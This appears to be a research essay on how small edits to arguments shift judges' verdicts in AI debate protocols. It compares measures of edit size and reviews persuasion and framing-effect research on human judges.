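With τ at 15%, a true majority of 80% appears as 71%, because more people can switch away from the majority than toward it. Differences shrink too, so an edit that changes the real opinions of 10% of judges in the same direction shifts verdicts by only 7 points. Noise therefore inflates the flip rate but shrinks the verdict shift. Clayton and colleagues correct for this by dividing the observed effect by 1 − 2τ. The correction helps show what judges think, but a debater in training benefits only from the 7-point shift in actual verdicts.

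When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two collections of human ratings used in AI research, the majority view of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency was directional, not just random, though random answers would also pull an average toward the middle of the scale. They accept that a person who picks the same answer 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning from, but they argue that a model should not learn variation that follows surface wording or presentation order.

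A majority vote can magnify a shared response to wording. Suppose each judge has a 52% chance of calling a bridge safe, and a rewording lowers that chance to 48%. With 1,001 independent judges, the chance that the majority calls the bridge safe falls from about 90% to about 10%.

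## What counts as a small change to an argument

Some of the disagreement between the four views comes from measuring edits differently. Tversky and Kahneman regarded "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" as the same in content, so they treated any shift in verdicts as an error. McKenzie and colleagues also count what a reader can infer from the speaker's choice of words, so they would consider the same edit larger. A 10-point shift in verdicts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the edit was.

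UK AISI asks for experiments on "small perturbations" but does not define them. Researchers could measure an edit by the number of words it changes, by a language model's similarity score, or by whether each version entails the other. They could also ask readers whether the two versions say the same thing, compare the inferences that readers draw from each, or use the change in a subclaim's stated probability. Four edits to the bridge argument show how much these measures can disagree:

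| Edit | Words deleted or inserted | Word overlap | Does each version entail the other? | Change in the subclaim's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The main girders are sound" becomes "The main girders are not sound" | 1 | 83% | No | 90 points |
| "The piers may survive a flood" becomes "The piers will survive a flood" | 2 | 71% | No | Depends on the reader |
| The sentence about the girders moves after the one about the load test | 16 | 100% | Yes | None |
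| "Inspectors found no cracks in the main girders" becomes "The people who examined the bridge's principal beams did not see any cracking" | 19 | 5% | Yes | None |

Word overlap is the number of distinct words that the two versions share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The 90-point figure holds if the debater is 95% sure of whichever version they write.

### Word counts and similarity scores

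Words are easy to count, but the two edits in the table that change a claim have the lowest counts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that the length of an edit has no fixed relation to whether it changes a claim. Changing "some" to "all" can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. Word overlap also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish flights from New York to Florida from flights from Florida to New York, an example from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019).

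Frias (2026) explains in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by replacing nearly all the words. In Frias's examples, the reversals had about 72% word overlap with the original, and the faithful rewrites had about 6%.

To compute a similarity score, a language model turns each text into a long list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so its maximum is 1. It depends heavily on topic and shared words, although it is meant to capture meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a score of 0.96. Frias also tested a working system that was supposed to raise an alarm when an instruction changed its meaning. It did so if the score fell below 0.60, but all 56 harmful changes scored at least 0.83, so it missed them all. Changes from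 "must" to "should" were among those it handled worst.

The score can even rise when it should fall. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences scored 0.96 when the only difference was that one said "may be available" and the other said "may very well be available". Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

Similarity scores contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best models ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. However, the set of examples was small and labelled by one person, and ordinary edits do not have matched word overlap.

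### Mutual entailment

One statement entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) counts two sentences as paraphrases if each entails the other. This test gives sensible results for all four edits to the bridge argument, but it doesn't measure how large a change is. Changing "may" to "will" fails the test, and so does changing "sound" to "not sound", although the first edit is surely smaller.

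The test also fails in mathematics. Any two mathematical truths entail each other, because each holds in every possible situation. If a number has no factor between 2 and 1,000 and none between 1,000 and 2,000, the claims about the two ranges are equivalent under this test. A debater could replace one with the other, or with 2 + 2 = 4, and the edit would count as no change.

Researchers usually have a language model decide whether one sentence entails another, but the model makes errors. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that such models agreed with people on 80% to 89% of pairs of answers. They do worse when the two sentences differ in length. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested pairs such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", and the average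 score was only 0.29 out of 1. A similarity model made the opposite mistake, averaging 0.91 on pairs of answers that contradicted each other. A researcher who used only one of these scores would either reject good paraphrases or accept reversals.

Entailment models can also confuse what someone expects with what happens. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), a model treated a sentence about a man who anticipated cold weather as evidence that the weather was cold. It also had trouble with "even though", a phrase debaters are likely to use when they concede a point.

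### What readers notice and infer

Asking people whether two texts say the same thing avoids these technical problems. Chen and colleagues had three people compare 478 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported. Agreement was 97% to 100% for changes of format, tone or clause order, 85% when the edit removed a hedge, and only 40% for elaborations, such as a phrase explaining a term. In one batch of 46 sentences with added material, one of the three thought that 32 of the additions changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so.

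Phrases that seem like padding can change a claim. Chen and colleagues' first set of padded sentences included phrases such as "as is well known", which assert that a fact is widely accepted. In 67% of these cases, most annotators thought the strength of the claim had changed. Readers can also miss a change. The pilot readers in the rhyme study saw no difference in meaning between a saying about "spenders" and one about "buyers".

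Readers may sincerely say that two texts mean the same thing and still draw different conclusions from them. For example, one text might say that a basketball player "made 40%" of their shots and the other that the player "missed 60%". Researchers can measure this difference with a split-ballot experiment, in which each group reads one version and both groups answer the same questions. For the bridge, they might ask how many defective welds are normal and how sure the debater seems.

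Researchers who measure the size of an edit by how much it changes readers' inferences have to decide which inferences to ask about. The verdict is itself an inference from the argument, so if they include it, any edit that shifts verdicts is large by definition, and no judge can be too sensitive to small edits. They therefore have to leave the verdict out and ask only about the subclaims and the speaker.

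### The change in a subclaim's probability

The debate theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues measures errors by ε, the limit on each subclaim's chance of being wrong. The natural equivalent for an edit is the change in a subclaim's stated probability, so lowering it from 95% to 90% is a 5-point edit. Of the six measures, only this one uses the same units as the theory's guarantees.

The main limitation of measuring an edit by the change in stated probabilities is that any edit that leaves them alone has a size of zero, however much it changes the text. The measure also treats a change from 50% to 55% as equal to one from 94% to 99%, since both are 5 points. But the second cuts the remaining doubt from 6% to 1%, and a judge deciding whether to open a bridge might reasonably care much more about it. Many arguments also contain no numbers, and readers differ over what probability a word like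 "may" implies.

### Checking that an edit preserves meaning

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem when they tried to fool programs that classify text. Pixel changes too small to see can alter a program's answer about an image. Every edit to a text is visible, so researchers replaced words with synonyms until the program changed its answer, and used similarity scores to keep the meaning the same. One popular method succeeded 85% to 95% of the time, which made the programs look very fragile.

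Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that many edits intended as rewordings changed the meaning of the text. In one film review, "riveting" became "baffling" and "ride" became "motorbike". They asked people whether edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". Edits from two leading methods for generating adversarial examples averaged 3.28 and 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if the meaning has changed.

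Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set a stricter limit, requiring a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar check. The average rating rose to about 4, and the success rate fell to between 5% and 15%. This limit also excludes many good paraphrases, so the true fragility may be somewhat higher. Still, much of the apparent sensitivity to wording was sensitivity to meaning, and researchers testing human judges could also confuse the two.

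In several studies from 2026, a language model writes complete paraphrases and other models filter them, whereas researchers previously relied on synonym lists and a single similarity score. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) keeps only paraphrases that a strict checker accepts as equivalent. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) requires two models to agree and entailment scores to be high in both directions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) adds human annotation and reports agreement above 92% on all four of its datasets.

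Human annotators are also now asked more specific questions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked them whether two sets of instructions required the same task. In *Brittlebench* (2026), experts decided whether an edited question could still be answered reliably with the original answer. When a model applied that test to 2,400 edits, only five failed, though deleting short words such as "of" or "to" sometimes made a quantity ambiguous.

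That test works for questions but not for arguments. Whether the bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries doesn't depend on what a debater writes, so the correct answer would stay the same even if the debater left out the load test. For arguments, annotators should instead judge whether someone with only the text would have reason to change their confidence in any subclaim.

Language models used as filters may also miss some of the edits that matter most. When Chen and colleagues removed hedges from scientific claims, the AI judges they tested changed their verdicts only 21% of the time, although people had agreed that these edits made the claims stronger. But those judges rated the claims rather than comparing the two versions, and a model that sees both side by side might do better.

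### Sensitivity as a ratio

Once researchers have chosen a measure of size, they can define

sensitivity = verdict shift ÷ edit size

Suppose judges state the probability that the bridge is safe. In one version, the debater lowers the stated probability of the subclaim about the piers from 95% to 85%, and the average verdict falls by 9 points. In another, the debater replaces the sentence about the girders with the long paraphrase, and the average verdict falls by 3 points. Other readers rate only the subclaims. They lower their rating of the subclaim about the piers by 10 points after the first edit, and of the one about the girders by 2 points after the second.

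| Measure of size | Sensitivity to the lower probability | Sensitivity to the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted or inserted | 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 | 3 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.16 |
| Change in readers' rating of the subclaim | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| Change in stated probability | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 | 3 ÷ 0, undefined |

These invented numbers show that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. The judges are almost 30 times as sensitive to the lower probability as to the paraphrase when the change is measured by word count, but more sensitive to the paraphrase when it is measured by readers' ratings. Ratios can be compared only within a row, because the units differ between rows.

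Under mutual entailment, every logically equivalent rewording has a size of zero, so researchers can report only the shift in verdicts and not its ratio to the size of the edit. The 10-point shift that remained in DeKay's experiment with complete descriptions is an example. Researchers who measure size by readers' inferences might get a finite and quite modest ratio from the same shift, so the fragile and information views can accept the same data and still disagree about how sensitive people are.

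Low sensitivity can be a fault. If the subclaims about the bridge are independent, lowering the probability for the piers by one point should lower the verdict by about 0.9 points. The invented judges responded correctly to that edit, and a judge with a sensitivity of zero would have ignored relevant information. Chen and colleagues found this problem in seven AI models used as judges. On average, the models changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered, though they kept it after 94.5% of those that should not have.

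The ratio of verdict change to edit size should use the verdict shift instead of the flip rate. As an edit shrinks to nothing, the shift should too, but baseline noise keeps the flip rate above zero. If 23% of judges change their verdict on rereading, as in the conjoint surveys, dividing the flip rate by the size of the edit would make the smallest edits appear to have enormous effects.

### A grading of edits

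No single number captures everything that an edit can change. An alternative is to grade edits by what they leave alone:

| Grade | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Line breaks, spacing, typeface | Every word and its position | Each subclaim starts on a new line |
| Wording | Words or sentence structure | The claims, their order and their prominence | "Detected" replaces "found" |
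| Order | The sequence of the reasons | Every sentence | The load test comes before the girders |
| Emphasis | Which facts stand out | What must be true for each claim to hold | "3% of the welds are defective" replaces "97% are sound" |
| Strength of one subclaim | How firm or broad that claim is | All the other subclaims | "Probably", or 90% instead of 95% |

An edit that changes several of these things belongs in the lowest row that applies. The table excludes edits that add, remove or reverse a subclaim, so inserting the single word "not" is never a small edit. Replacing "may" with "will" changes the strength of one subclaim.

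Other researchers already separate some of these grades. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests AI judges separately on changes of layout, paraphrases and reversals of meaning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 2.9% of AI verdicts changed after a change of format, 5.3% after a change of tone and 8.4% after a change of clause order. Removing a hedge changed 21% of verdicts, and strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", changed 44.5%. Both of these edits strengthen a claim, but making it broader changed verdicts more often than making it firmer, so experimenters should record the two separately.

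The formal theory covers only the strength of a subclaim, and only once someone has turned the words into an answer or a probability. It does not cover layout, wording or emphasis. In prover-estimator debate, Bob states probabilities, so a fall from 95% to 90% is visible. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice answers each subclaim with yes or no, so adding "probably" either reverses an answer or does nothing. The theory also implies that the order of the subclaims doesn't matter when the rule is that all of them, or a majority, must hold, but a person who reads the reasons in a different order may still react differently.

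Most framing experiments test emphasis, while the detective-story debates mix several grades of change. Liu and colleagues added jargon without changing the planned arguments or evidence, but their anchoring edits also moved information around, and their longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason. The 8.6-point shift is an average over all these edits. They also kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of six AI judges moved toward the favoured side and none moved away. Selecting edits for their effect probably makes the shift larger than a typical edit of the same grade would produce.

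## When judges follow the argument and when they follow surface cues

The four views also differ on whether careful reading makes surface features harmless. If wording and presentation mislead only inattentive people, developers could solve much of the problem by paying judges well and giving them plenty of time. The best-known theory of persuasion partly supports this idea. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it around 1980 to explain why a speaker's status changes people's minds in some experiments and not in others.

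### The elaboration likelihood model

"Elaboration" means checking the arguments in a message against what one already knows and thinking of points for and against them. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, how much readers elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. They have to want to evaluate the arguments, perhaps because the outcome affects them. They also need enough knowledge and time, and freedom from distraction.

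When people are both motivated and able to think carefully about an argument, their opinions depend mainly on its quality. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. When either motivation or ability is low, people take the peripheral route and rely on peripheral cues, such as the argument's length or the speaker's status, which can sway them without bearing on the argument's merits. The two routes are the ends of a continuum of elaboration, which is how much people think about the argument. As elaboration increases, the quality of the argument has more influence and peripheral cues have less.

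The model has no equation, but a simple one captures the main idea. Let *m* be motivation and *a* ability, each between 0 and 1, and let

elaboration = *m* × *a*

Suppose a cue has its maximum effect when elaboration is 0 and none when it is 1. For a judge with *a* = 0.9, doubling motivation from 0.5 to 1 cuts the cue's effect from 55% of its maximum to 10%. For a judge with *a* = 0.3, the same increase cuts it only from 85% to 70%. Paying judges more would therefore do little to reduce the cue's effect on those who cannot follow the argument.

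Careful reading should make a judge more sensitive to some edits and less sensitive to others. A judge who thinks about the bridge argument should respond more to the word "probably" than a judge who skims, because the word is part of the case for the bridge. The careful judge should respond less to extra length that adds no evidence.

### The 1981 experiment

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 University of Missouri students a recording in favour of a new final exam that everyone would have to pass to graduate. Half the students read that the university might introduce such changes the following year, and the other half read that it might do so in ten years, when they would have left. Half believed the recording was based on a report by a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and the other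 half believed it was based on a report by a class at a local high school. The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The same man read every version, and all versions were the same length.

The table shows how favourable the students were to the exam afterwards, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
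|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, from the school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, from the school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, the average gap between strong and weak arguments was 1.1, and the gap between the two sources was 0.1. Among the other students, the gaps were 0.3 for the arguments and 0.7 for the source. Each version had only about 18 listeners, and the difference between the two groups in the effect of the source was barely significant. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, found the same pattern in an experiment with magazine advertisements that used sports celebrities in place of the commission.

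Students who might have to take the exam remembered no more of the arguments than other students did, and how much students remembered was unrelated to how much they agreed. So developers cannot tell from a memory test whether a judge has weighed an argument. Hiding the debaters' identities may not remove the influence of apparent expertise, because strong arguments also make a speaker seem more qualified. Strong arguments raised ratings of the speaker's qualifications by 2.7 points on an 11-point scale, while the description of the source changed them by 1.1 points.

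### What makes an argument strong

Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by testing them on other students. They counted an argument as strong if it led mainly to favourable thoughts and weak if it led mainly to objections. One strong argument was that exam scores had stopped falling at universities that introduced the exam. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

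Daniel O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this definition is circular. If strong arguments are defined as the ones that persuade people who think about them, it is not a discovery that thoughtful people find them more persuasive. And if an experiment fails, researchers can always say that the arguments were not really strong or the participants were not really thinking.

The objection applies to only some of the 1981 results. The definition does not guarantee that students will think harder about an exam they may have to take, or that they will then pay less attention to who wrote the report. But the definition leaves open what people respond to when they think carefully.

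*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) tested whether Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments were also better than their weak ones by a standard that did not depend on people's reactions. Two assessors checked nine strong and nine weak arguments from their materials against a list of critical questions, such as whether another explanation was plausible. About 25% of the answers for the weak arguments revealed a fault, compared with 3% for the strong ones.

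Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguish how likely an argument's claimed consequence is from how desirable it is. For example, higher starting salaries are a more desirable result of an exam than greater anxiety among students, however good the evidence for either. When Areni and Lutz asked people to rate Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments, the two sets differed in desirability but not in likelihood.

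The 2002 paper then tested likelihood separately, with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. Everyone read about the same three benefits of a new oral exam, but half read weaker evidence for them. For example, the stronger version said that grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, and the weaker version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The tutorials might explain the whole improvement. The weaker evidence made no significant difference to opinions, even among students who believed they might have to take the exam. Only two of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned any of the weaknesses.

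With 15 students per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on opinions, but chance is unlikely to explain why there were so few objections. This matters a lot for debate, because a question such as whether a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries is entirely about likelihood. Much of the evidence that careful readers follow the argument may instead show that they notice whether its conclusion is attractive. But the students did not hear from an opponent, who could have pointed out the tutorials in one sentence.

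### Attempts to replicate the model's predictions

According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter combined 134 effects and supported the model's main prediction that strong arguments have a bigger advantage over weak ones when people think carefully. Ratings of how strong each study's manipulation was did not reliably predict the size of its effect, which is a little surprising if the model is right. Combining studies also does not fix the problem of how a strong argument is defined.

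A large replication gave less support to a well-known version of the prediction. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris compared students high and low in need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy demanding thought. Argument quality mattered more to the students who enjoyed thinking, and this interaction accounted for about 17% of the relevant variation in ratings. The Many Labs 3 project (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the test with 2,365 people. They still rated strong arguments higher than weak ones, but need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of that gap. The interaction accounted for at most about 0.2% of the variation.

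Ebersole's team had used a six-item questionnaire, which measured need for cognition less reliably than the original 34 items. They thought this was unlikely to explain the result fully in such a large sample. Petty and Cacioppo suggested several limitations of the replication, and in 2017 Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them. They found the original pattern with their revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure.

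*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then repeated this comparison with 1,219 people at nine sites. The revised procedure again produced the interaction, which accounted for only about 2% of the variation (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6% to 5%). This estimate is clearly above the one from Many Labs 3, so the materials may matter, but the direct comparison found no significant difference between the two procedures. People who enjoy thinking probably do respond somewhat more to the quality of arguments, but the effect is much smaller than the 1983 study suggested. These replications tested a personality trait, so they provide little evidence on whether an important decision makes people read more carefully.

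### Surface features that affect careful readers

Even in the elaboration likelihood model, careful reading only partly protects judges from surface features, because these can affect how judges think about an argument. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment that turned statements into rhetorical questions, a change of wording and little else. This made uninvolved people think more about the message but disrupted the thinking of people who were already involved. If a debater asks "Didn't the deck bend less than the design allows?", an inattentive judge may look at the load test more closely, while an attentive one may be distracted from the argument. Such opposite effects could help explain why O'Keefe and Hoeken found that rhetorical questions make little difference on average.

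A moderate distraction can make a weak argument more persuasive, because readers think of fewer objections. The same distraction usually makes a strong argument less persuasive, because it interrupts favourable thoughts. Debaters therefore have a reason to make a speech hard to think about if their case is bad and to keep it clear if their case is good.

Mood can also affect careful readers. Simply Psychology describes an experiment with an advertisement for a pen. People in a good mood who were not thinking much liked the pen because they felt good, while those who were thinking hard liked it because their mood led them to think of more good things about it. A reassuring tone might similarly lead a careful judge to notice the favourable side of an ambiguous inspection report.

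### Two rival accounts

Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model at about the same time. It also distinguishes careful from superficial processing, but describes superficial processing as the use of simple rules such as "experts can be trusted" and "length means strength". In this model, people think only until they are confident enough in their answer, and they can use these rules while also examining the arguments.

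In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), highly involved people changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Less involved people were influenced by how much they liked the speaker but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, since people can notice that there are many arguments while ignoring the arguments' content, so they used eight arguments in every version of their own experiment. In a 1984 study, Petty and Cacioppo found that adding arguments persuaded uninvolved people almost regardless of quality, while only strong arguments persuaded involved people.

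Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that people process cues and arguments in the same way, rather than through two kinds of processing. In their account, called the unimodel, both are evidence that people use in if-then inferences. "If an expert believes it, it is true" works in the same way as "if the deck bent very little, the bridge is strong". The effect of the evidence depends on how relevant it seems and how hard it is to process. In the classic experiments, the arguments were usually longer than the cues and came after them, so people may have ignored the arguments because they were harder to process.

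These accounts predict different verdicts in some cases:

| Case | Elaboration likelihood | Heuristic-systematic | Single process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful judge who understands the argument learns that the speaker is a bridge engineer | Little effect | May add to the effect of the argument | Little effect if the argument seems more relevant |
| A distracted judge reads one short, strong argument | Little effect | Little effect | Clear effect |
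| A distracted judge reads two pages about the speaker's career | Some effect | Some effect | Little effect |

Experiments on the last two cases support the single-process account. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, reports that short arguments at the start of a message influenced people with little motivation, as cues usually do. A long description of the speaker's expertise influenced people only when they were not distracted. Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model reply that the same information can be a cue for one reader and an argument for another. That is plausible, but it lets the model fit almost any result after the fact.

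Under the single-process account, the concern for debate is that judges favor simple arguments, rather than that they follow surface cues. A short, wrong objection may beat a correct reply that takes a page to explain, even if neither debater uses rhetorical tricks.

### Paid judges and hard technical questions

A paid judge who reads a debate about an unfamiliar technical subject has high motivation and low ability. The 1981 experiment did not test this combination, because any student could understand the arguments about the exam. Simply Psychology gives the example of jurors who want to decide correctly but cannot follow an expert witness's jargon, so they judge the witness by credentials or confidence. It cites no study of jurors, so the example only illustrates the prediction.

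All three accounts imply that such a judge will rely on whatever is easy to understand, but they differ about the effect of paying the judge more. In the elaboration likelihood model, extra motivation should slightly reduce the influence of cues or leave it unchanged. In the heuristic-systematic model, it could increase their influence, because a motivated judge wants to be more confident and may search harder for other signs of who is right if the arguments don't settle the matter. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 study in which personal relevance increased the influence of the speaker's expertise, though only among people with a strong preference for certainty.

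Judges may also be less motivated when developers use many of them to average out noise. Petty and colleagues list the number of people responsible for evaluating a message as one factor that affects how carefully each person thinks about it. Judges who know that 99 others are reading the same debate may leave the hard work to the others, so it might be better not to tell judges how many there are.

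Raising judges' ability to follow the argument looks more promising than raising their motivation. Debate already reduces the knowledge a judge needs by narrowing the dispute to one small question, and developers can give judges definitions and more time. Developers can also limit both sides to the same number of words and claims, which removes the simplest length cues.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted AI persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which fits the prediction for judges with low ability. People may have used the number of claims as a cue, or they may have considered each claim carefully without being able to tell which were false. Better pay might help in the first case but not in the second. Researchers could distinguish the two by varying the number and accuracy of claims separately and giving some judges a way to check them.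 If judges were counting claims without weighing them, adding false claims would still make an argument more persuasive even when checking was easy.

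## Whether some judges are less affected than others

If some people resist the effects of wording no matter what they read, developers could test candidates and hire the most resistant as judges, or try to train the others to resist them. Both plans require measuring one person's resistance, which is harder than measuring an average effect across a group.

### How researchers score resistance to framing

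The usual measure comes from a set of decision-making tests that Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published in 2007. It contains 14 problems, half on risky-choice framing and half on attribute framing, and each person answers a positive and a negative version of every problem. UBC Sauder's *Adult Decision Making Competence*, a page in an inventory of such tests, gives an example in which a pesticide threatens 1,200 endangered animals. Option A saves 600 of them for sure. Option B has a 75% chance of saving 800 and a 25% chance of saving none. People answer on a scale from 1 (definitely A) to 6 (definitely B). Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, give the scoring rule:

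resistance = 1 − average absolute difference between the two ratings

Someone who answers 2 to one version and 5 to the other has a difference of 3 on that problem.

Because the rule ignores the direction of the difference, baseline noise also lowers the score. Suppose a judge is torn between 3 and 4 and picks one at random each time. The two ratings will differ by a point half the time, giving an average difference of 0.5 even with no framing effect. Geiger, Vintr and Rachev (2022), in *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale*, tested 506 students in Bulgaria and North America and found average differences of about 1.0 on the risky-choice problems and 0.5 on the attribute problems. The attribute half of the scale may therefore measure little besides noise. Scoring only differences in the expected direction would help, but people swayed by the wording in opposite directions on different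 problems would then look unaffected.

The students saw the two versions about ten minutes apart. Geiger and colleagues point out that the scores therefore reflect how consistent the students stayed, not how well they resisted the first wording.

### Intelligence, numeracy and thinking style

Intelligent people seem to have little advantage when they see only one wording. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many biases, including framing effects, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, this holds when different people see different versions, and the evidence comes from university samples, which vary less in ability than the general population.

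Need for cognition, the enjoyment of demanding thought, shows a similar pattern. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) describes an experiment in which people high in need for cognition gave more consistent answers when they saw both versions, but were no less affected when they saw only one. Another study showed people both versions a week apart and found no such link. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking are better at recognising a problem they answered a few minutes ago.

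In two experiments, Mandel and Kapler asked 190 students and 316 online workers to imagine that a $600 investment had gone bad. Participants could keep exactly $200 or take a one-third chance of keeping everything, but half of them read the options described as losses. Need for cognition, open-minded thinking, confidence with numbers and cognitive reflection did not predict who would choose the option that the wording favoured.

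One choice reveals very little about a person, however. Suppose a wording effect of 24 points, as in DeKay's standard comparison, means that 24% of people follow the wording and the other 76% always choose the same option. If each person sees one version at random, half of that 76% will get the wording that favours their usual choice. So 62% of people will appear to follow the wording, but about three in five of them would have chosen the same option under either version. A link between thinking style and following the wording would therefore have to be strong to show up clearly in samples of a few hundred.

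The evidence on numeracy, or skill with numbers, is mixed. In one experiment that Mandel and Kapler review, less numerate people were more affected by whether a student's exam result appeared as 74% correct or 26% incorrect. Numeracy made no difference in a study of medication risks, and *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* reports that more numerate people were more affected.

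Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a tempting answer before giving it. The standard test asks, for example, how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that scores on this test predicted performance on a range of bias problems better than measures of cognitive ability did. But the test also requires arithmetic. When Sinayev and Peters (2015) separated the two skills in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, numerical ability accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, and reflection added nothing.

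One of their measures resembles the task of a judge who states probabilities. They asked people for the chance of having a car accident in the next five years and, separately, for the chance of avoiding one. Answers of 40% and 80% are inconsistent because the two should add up to 100%. Developers could ask judges for the chance that a bridge is safe and the chance that it is unsafe, and have a program flag answers that do not add up to 100%. That would catch some inconsistent verdicts without having to select numerate judges.

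Age does not seem to be a useful predictor of who is less affected either. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2012), in *Explaining Adult Age Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, note that some decision skills decline with age while others hold steady or improve. *Influential Cognitive Processes on Framing Biases in Aging* found no significant effect of age on framing overall, though older adults were more affected when the stakes were $100, the highest amount tested.

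Some published correlations are much stronger, but they are for the whole set of decision tests. UBC Sauder lists a correlation of 0.61 between the overall score and a test of abstract reasoning, and 0.50 between the overall score and reading comprehension. The overall score includes tasks such as applying a stated rule to a table of DVD players, so it is not surprising that people who reason well score highly.

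### Whether resistance is a lasting trait

Parker and colleagues tested 146 people at 19 and again at 30. Their overall scores correlated at 0.50, but their framing scores correlated at only 0.17. The version for 19-year-olds had just five framing problems, and answers to them were almost unrelated, with an internal consistency of 0.19 (1 is perfect). The adult version reached 0.70. The standard correction for unreliable tests divides the observed correlation by √(0.19 × 0.70), which raises it to about 0.47. This crude estimate suggests that people may differ in lasting ways that the tests barely detect.

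Any trait that makes some judges less affected would probably be narrow. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reviews research showing that people's scores for different biases are only weakly correlated, so there seems to be no general susceptibility to bias. A judge who is unaffected by whether an argument counts the people "saved" or the people who "die" may still be swayed by repetition or by the order of the speeches.

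### Philosophers, courtroom judges and other experts

Philosophers analyse arguments for a living, so they should be a good test of whether training helps. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved, a shift of 47 points, compared with 40 points among the others.

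The order of questions also affected the philosophers as much as the other participants. In one problem, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, participants rated diverting it 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone saves the five by pushing or dropping a person into the boxcar's path. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, knew the problem well or said their opinion was already stable.

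*Clarifying the reliability paradox* warns that unreliable measures can hide differences between groups. Unreliable measures are unlikely to have hidden a much smaller framing effect among philosophers, because the effect measured in philosophers was, if anything, slightly larger.

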